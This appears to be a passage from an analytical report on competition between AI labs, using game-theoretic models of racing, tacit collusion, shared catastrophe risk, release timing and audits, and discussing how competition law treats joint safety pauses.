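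The change fits the model of the safer lab, which loses by stopping alone while its rivals race. But the same reasoning applies whenever a less careful rival exists, and one nearly always will. The old commitment was also evidence of how much the company valued safety, because keeping it could have been expensive, whereas a freedom to pause requires no sacrifice until the company uses it. Still, a promise the company expected to break would have been worth little, and admitting that in advance is more honest than breaking it during a crisis.

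### Every lab can think it is the safest

It is convenient for a lab to believe that it is safer than its rival, because the belief turns the technology's risk from a reason to stay out into a reason to race. Suppose two labs each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 15%, so at least one of them is wrong. If each expects the other to race, both run at a speed of about 2.8, more than five times as fast as two labs that care only about profit, and the technology arrives in about two months on average. If they instead agreed that the risk was 15% whichever lab won, both would stay out.

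The two labs that distrust each other would also stay out if each were sure the other would, and both would be better off by their own estimates. But each enters once the other's speed exceeds 0.075, so a modest suspicion is enough to start the race.

One lab may be safer than the others, and it shouldn't have to ignore that because its rivals make the same claim. But it is hard for a lab to know whether it is safer. In the example, an advantage of less than half a percentage point decided whether the lab entered, yet Anthropic says the science of evaluating models can't reliably show whether its own have crossed a danger threshold. Comparing them with a rival's unreleased system must be even harder. Outside reviewers with access to several labs could test such claims better than the labs, which have an interest in the answer.

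### Does another lab speed up the rest?

Critics also say that a safety-minded lab speeds up the race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. It says Anthropic later released models that did push it, including Claude 3 Opus.

In the race equation, a profit-seeker with no competitor runs at 0.224, so the technology arrives after about four and a half years on average, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the safer lab enters, it runs at 1.60 and the rival speeds up to 0.61, which cuts the average wait to about five months. The safer lab wins 72% of the time, so if it is right about the risks, the chance of catastrophe falls to 11.4%. If it is wrong and its own risk is also 15%, the chance of catastrophe stays at 15% and the world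 has four fewer years to prepare.

Even a lab that is right about its advantage could increase the total risk by entering the race. This would happen if the hurry raised both labs' risks by more than about 3.6 percentage points.

The usual reply is that others are racing anyway, and it has some merit. If the lab joins several rivals with a combined speed of 2, and they don't react, the average wait falls only from six months to just under three. The risk falls from 15% to 12.2% if the lab's estimates are right. Entry is therefore easier to defend in a crowded race than in one with a single leader. The reply is weaker for labs that joined early, when there were fewer competitors.

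### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue mainly against governments that want to reach AGI before a rival country, though they think their arguments also defeat the moral case for racing. They begin with a table of payoffs that supporters of racing might accept. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.

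They then lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as if neither country had raced, because winning may not bring domination. A rival can steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or stay only slightly behind. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

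That is true only in the strict sense. With the new numbers, a country still never does worse by racing, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back (own reading of their payoffs). The table alone therefore can't show that a country should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They argue that racing persuades the rival that racing is necessary, so the fear of a race can cause one, and that a country that holds back can use deterrence or cooperation to change its rival's mind.

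Some of their arguments apply directly to a safety-minded lab. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Testing for danger is also of little use to a lab that can't stop if the tests find it. A lab at the frontier therefore gains access to the newest systems but loses time to learn from them, and the loss could outweigh the gain. Technical safety work also does little to stop a government from misusing an AI that obeys it, or to prevent a war started by a country that fears losing the race.

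In 2025 they claimed that no race to AGI was under way, pointing to limited government investment, researchers moving between leading labs, and developers releasing models that anyone could download. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and the May 2026 draft of Tan's paper treats the United States and China as already racing. If that is right, it may be too late to prevent a race, though not necessarily to slow one down.

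A single lab also has less influence over its rivals than a government does. If it held back, several others would still be competing, and they might not take its restraint as a sign that they could relax. This is the main reason to doubt that the argument against national racing carries over to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what an actor should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no actor ever is. In its argument for changing its policy, Anthropic assumes something close to this, that the other developers would carry on if one stopped.

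## Whether concerned rivals can hold back together

A lab has little reason to stop if it expects its rivals to carry on, but it may have good reason to stop if they would stop too. Rivals in ordinary markets have often held back together, usually to keep prices up, and economists can say fairly precisely when such restraint lasts.

### Restraint without a contract

In tacit collusion, rivals keep output low without agreeing to, because each expects that cheating now would bring tougher competition later. In the linear market, two profit-seekers who split the monopoly quantity each earn 1/8 a period. If one cheats by selling 3/8, it earns 0.1406 in that period. If its rival then returns to Cournot competition for good, both earn 1/9 a period from then on. The cheater therefore gains 0.0156 once and loses 0.0139 in every later period.

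Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is what a unit of profit in the next period is worth today. All later periods together count for δ/(1 − δ), so the restraint lasts if

δ/(1 − δ) × 0.0139 ≥ 0.0156.

This requires a δ of at least 0.529, the critical discount factor, which is the least weight firms must give to future gains for an unspoken agreement to hold. A firm that discounts at 5% a year and can observe its rival's sales every year has a δ of about 0.95, so two such firms should easily sustain an agreement. The critical factor rises to 0.643 with five firms and 0.752 with ten (own calculation), because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more of the others' sales to take.

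### Concern leaves less to collude on

Now give both firms a concern weight of θ and let them hold output at the level that maximises the sum of their two objectives. Each then sells 1/(4(1 − θ)), while in competition each would sell 1/(3 − 2θ). Repeating the comparison of cheating, cooperating and competing, with V in place of profit, gives a critical discount factor of

(3 − 2θ)² / (17 − 24θ + 8θ²).

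The table shows what this means (own calculation).

| θ of both firms | Total output if they cooperate | Total output if they compete | One-off gain from cheating | Loss in each later period | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.0156 | 0.0139 | 0.529 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.769 | 0.0098 | 0.0083 | 0.540 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 | 0.558 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

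The critical factor hardly changes, but the firms' gain from cooperating shrinks by seven eighths as θ rises from 0 to 0.4 and disappears at 1/2. When firm 1 sells another unit, the price falls and firm 2 loses q₂ in revenue, but firm 2 also values the buyers' gain at θ × (q₁ + q₂). If both firms sell the same amount and θ is 1/2, these two effects cancel, so the firms gain nothing by cooperating.

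In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms' Ability to Collude* (2012), Lambertini and Tampieri also find that concern for consumers works against collusion. In their model, putting weight on consumer surplus makes a Cournot duopoly more competitive under both full and partial collusion. Firms collude partially when they are too impatient to sustain the joint optimum.

In their model, by contrast, a weight on pollution makes partial collusion less competitive and has no effect on full collusion. The linear market gives a similar result for full collusion. A firm that charges itself k for each unit it makes behaves as if the most any buyer would pay were 1 − k instead of 1. That shrinks the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion, so the critical factor stays at 0.529 (own calculation).

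Cunha and Mota (2020), in *Coordinated Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, extend the result to differentiated products and to firms whose unit costs rise with output. By the formulas in Mota's thesis, *Essays on Collusion* (2020), which includes the same study, the critical factor for identical goods rises from 0.516 without concern to 0.537 at θ = 0.4 (own calculation). Rising unit costs make these values slightly lower than those in the table, but the factor still rises with concern.

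In that model θ can go above 1/2 before profits disappear, and cooperating firms then produce more than competing ones. At θ = 0.6 they sell 0.77 in total instead of 0.71 (own calculation). Each firm wants to serve more people but would bear the whole loss if it expanded alone, and cooperation lets them share it. Cunha and Mota conclude that collusion between responsible firms can benefit consumers, though they advise competition authorities to be careful with such firms. This advice is sensible because the result requires a high weight θ, which an authority can't observe. If only one firm is concerned, its weight is low and the goods are close substitutes, the concerned firm is more tempted to cheat than its rival.

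### Restraint that lowers a shared risk

In a price cartel, buyers pay more because the sellers hold back. Two firms could also agree to hold back because their product endangers everyone, including themselves, and the gains and losses from that agreement are different.

Suppose each firm seeks profit but also loses k for every unit that either of them sells. With k = 0.1, the firms sell 0.6 in total when they compete, while their joint optimum is 0.4. Holding back together is worth 0.02 a period to each firm, 44% more than in the ordinary cartel. The gain from cheating also grows by 44%, so the critical factor is still 0.529 (own calculation). A shared harm therefore gives firms more to gain from an agreement without making it harder to sustain, whereas concern for consumers gives them less to gain.

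Suppose two firms have both concerns, and each puts a weight of 1/2 on consumer surplus and on a harm to outsiders of 0.2 per unit. Their objectives then add up to total welfare, net of the harm. Together they sell 0.9 if they compete and 0.8 if they cooperate. The lower output is best for society, although the price rises from 0.1 to 0.2 (own calculation). When both firms are this concerned about consumers, cooperating gives them no motive to raise prices for profit, only a motive to limit harm. Two profit-seeking firms that announced the same pact would mostly be acting as a cartel.

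Restraint in a race is harder to enforce than restraint in a market. A cartel punishes a cheater in later periods, but a lab that cheats may win, and then there may be no later periods. Suppose a lab can hide its cheating for L years, the race ends at a rate of h a year, and all payoffs stop at that point. The condition for restraint becomes

e^(−(r + h)L) ≥ 0.529.

At a discount rate of 5% and with no expected end to the competition, the agreement could hold even if cheating stayed hidden for more than twelve years. If the technology is a year away on average, cheating must be detected within about seven months, and if it is six months away, in under four months (own calculation). The cheater's better chance of winning would shorten these periods further.

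Fudenberg and Koh reach a related conclusion with a model built for AI in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a shared disaster, which becomes more likely the further ahead of safety that firm gets. Racing is the only equilibrium when the disaster risk, the pace of safety progress and the firms' running earnings are low. Pacing is the only equilibrium when they are high. In between, either can happen, presumably depending on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time before deployment.

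### More labs and more speed

Adding firms makes a cartel harder to sustain, and it seems to make caution harder to sustain too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

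Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. In UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here whether firms are in it depends on the number of competitors.

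The same cutoff matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the resources on safety, but with more firms than the cutoff, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with two or three labs. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, which conflicts with ordinary competition policy.

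A firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety leads its rivals to slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In a Cournot duopoly, by contrast, a firm that holds back gives its rival a reason to expand. Albuquerque, a finance professor, has a more general theory of such leadership, which gives conditions under which a first mover that commits to a social objective brings its whole industry to an outcome that all the firms prefer.

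*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab achieves by taking the lead in slowing down. In its model, three labs choose how much computing power to spend on research during a "takeoff" from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4%. If just one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down less than it does, and the risk falls by only part of that amount.

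Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and describes them as illustrative. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose the scenario's speed. The calculation shows how much a common rule would change if the scenario were right, but does not test whether it is.

Gan's more useful result for concerned labs separates two causes of speed. Labs compete for the prize, and each ignores the danger its speed adds for the others. Averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed, the contest explains 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. A lab that counted its rivals' losses as fully as its own would remove the second cause, so on this measure concern could close between a third and a little over half of the gap (own reading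 of Gan's figures). Concern would not change the contest, and enmity between labs would strengthen it.

In the model, open publication of research would remove both causes, because no lab could get ahead and every lab's research would move all of them forward. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals.

### When to release

Labs could also hold back by delaying release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each choose whether to deploy an AI system now or test it privately for a period. Early deployment wins a larger market share and shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. The two systems' risks are correlated because labs build them in similar ways.

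Competition can then produce a race to the bottom, in which both firms deploy although they would earn more together by waiting. A stronger first-mover advantage makes this more likely, and so does greater similarity between the systems. Going first is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe, because the firm then keeps a lead over a rival that is also in the market. Similar systems are more often safe together. In some cases each firm would wait if the other did, and both rush only because each fears missing out. An agreement would be easiest to keep in these cases, since neither firm would want to break it.

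Firms can also wait too long. If private testing tells them little and their systems are alike, each prefers to let the other go first and learn from its experience. Both may then wait when they would do better together by deploying. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from deploying too early to waiting too long, and finally to a point where neither would deploy early even if they coordinated. An agreement to wait is therefore useful mainly when that chance is at the lower end of the range studied, because in the middle of the range the firms already wait too long.

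Choi and colleagues also calculate how much liability would give a lone firm the right incentives. The ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does should equal the ratio of its customers' gain to its profit. The monopolist in the linear market earns 1/4 and its buyers gain 1/8, so it should be liable for two thirds of the harm (own calculation). With two firms, liability set this way aligns their joint interest with society's but doesn't stop either from rushing to be first. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before the system does further harm, so it excludes the disasters that worry the labs most.

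### What players did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

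Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Players often chose Unsafe even at 90%.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, and it is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but in the fullest models this effect was statistically significant only after controlling for each player's first move. The effect applied when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead if anything made another Unsafe choice more likely, by this report's own reading of the coefficients.

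The opponent's last move predicted behaviour much more reliably. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled after seeing the other player choose it (own calculation from the same estimates). Copying the other player's last move punishes recklessness, which tacit restraint requires, but it also makes a race hard to leave once it has started. However, each player in this experiment risked only its own setback, so the results don't show how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin both.

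### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the companies accepted four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the labs to race as fast as before, since each would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could lead labs to do more safety work. But in the model, even if every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of the assumed 5%, the risk under racing would fall only from 75% to 54%.

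Gan also reports that Amodei and others object to slowing down because a lab that does so may lose its commercial lead. Signing an accord that does not limit speed puts little of that lead at risk, so the signatures are weak evidence of how much the companies would give up. Agreeing to a speed limit would be a better test, but only if the companies could verify one another's compliance.

Research is harder to check than prices. A cartel member can look up its rival's price, but only insiders can see what a lab spends on a training run or what an unreleased model can do. Outside inspectors with access to chips and records could shorten the time for which cheating stays hidden. In the calculation above, that time determines whether restraint holds. But Tan finds that verification slows a race during development and then introduces instability near the end, when a lab could break out and deploy.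 Inspections would have to become more frequent as the technology came closer, and a schedule fixed years ahead would probably fail in that final period.

### What competition law allows

Article 101 of the EU treaty and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibit cartels, and an agreement between labs to train fewer or smaller models looks like an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court replied that anyone who thinks competition is harmful in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

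Felstead argues that fear of an investigation can deter labs from joint safety projects even when those projects would be lawful. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Until then, labs could at least consult guidelines from 2000 in which the Justice Department and the FTC recognised that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers.

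The forms of cooperation that Felstead lists carry quite different risks. Labs can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, or report incidents to one another, without limiting what anyone sells. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include those two labs, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, already runs an information-sharing arrangement. Felstead also lists a joint pause once models cross a danger threshold, which is the form closest to a cartel. Felstead wants legislation and official guidance that would give such arrangements legal clarity and safe harbours.

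A pause in research need not raise prices in the short run, because labs could use the spare chips to serve more people with their existing models. A competition authority could allow an agreement that limited training but left labs free to compete for customers and on prices and usage limits, and treat any clause on those as a sign of a cartel. Buyers would still lose something, because better models would arrive later.

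There is little evidence that companies given more legal freedom to coordinate would use it for good ends. In *Can Collusion Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2025), pairs of experimental firms chose between a "fair" product and an "unfair" one that harmed a third party, and only some pairs were allowed to coordinate. Permission to coordinate had no significant effect on the share of fair products sold. The participants' concern for the third party predicted their choices well. A safe harbour might help labs that already want to slow down but do little to make other labs want to.

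A law that limited every lab's pace would avoid the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a statute haven't made an agreement with each other. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a lab may call for rules out of self-interest rather than concern for the public.
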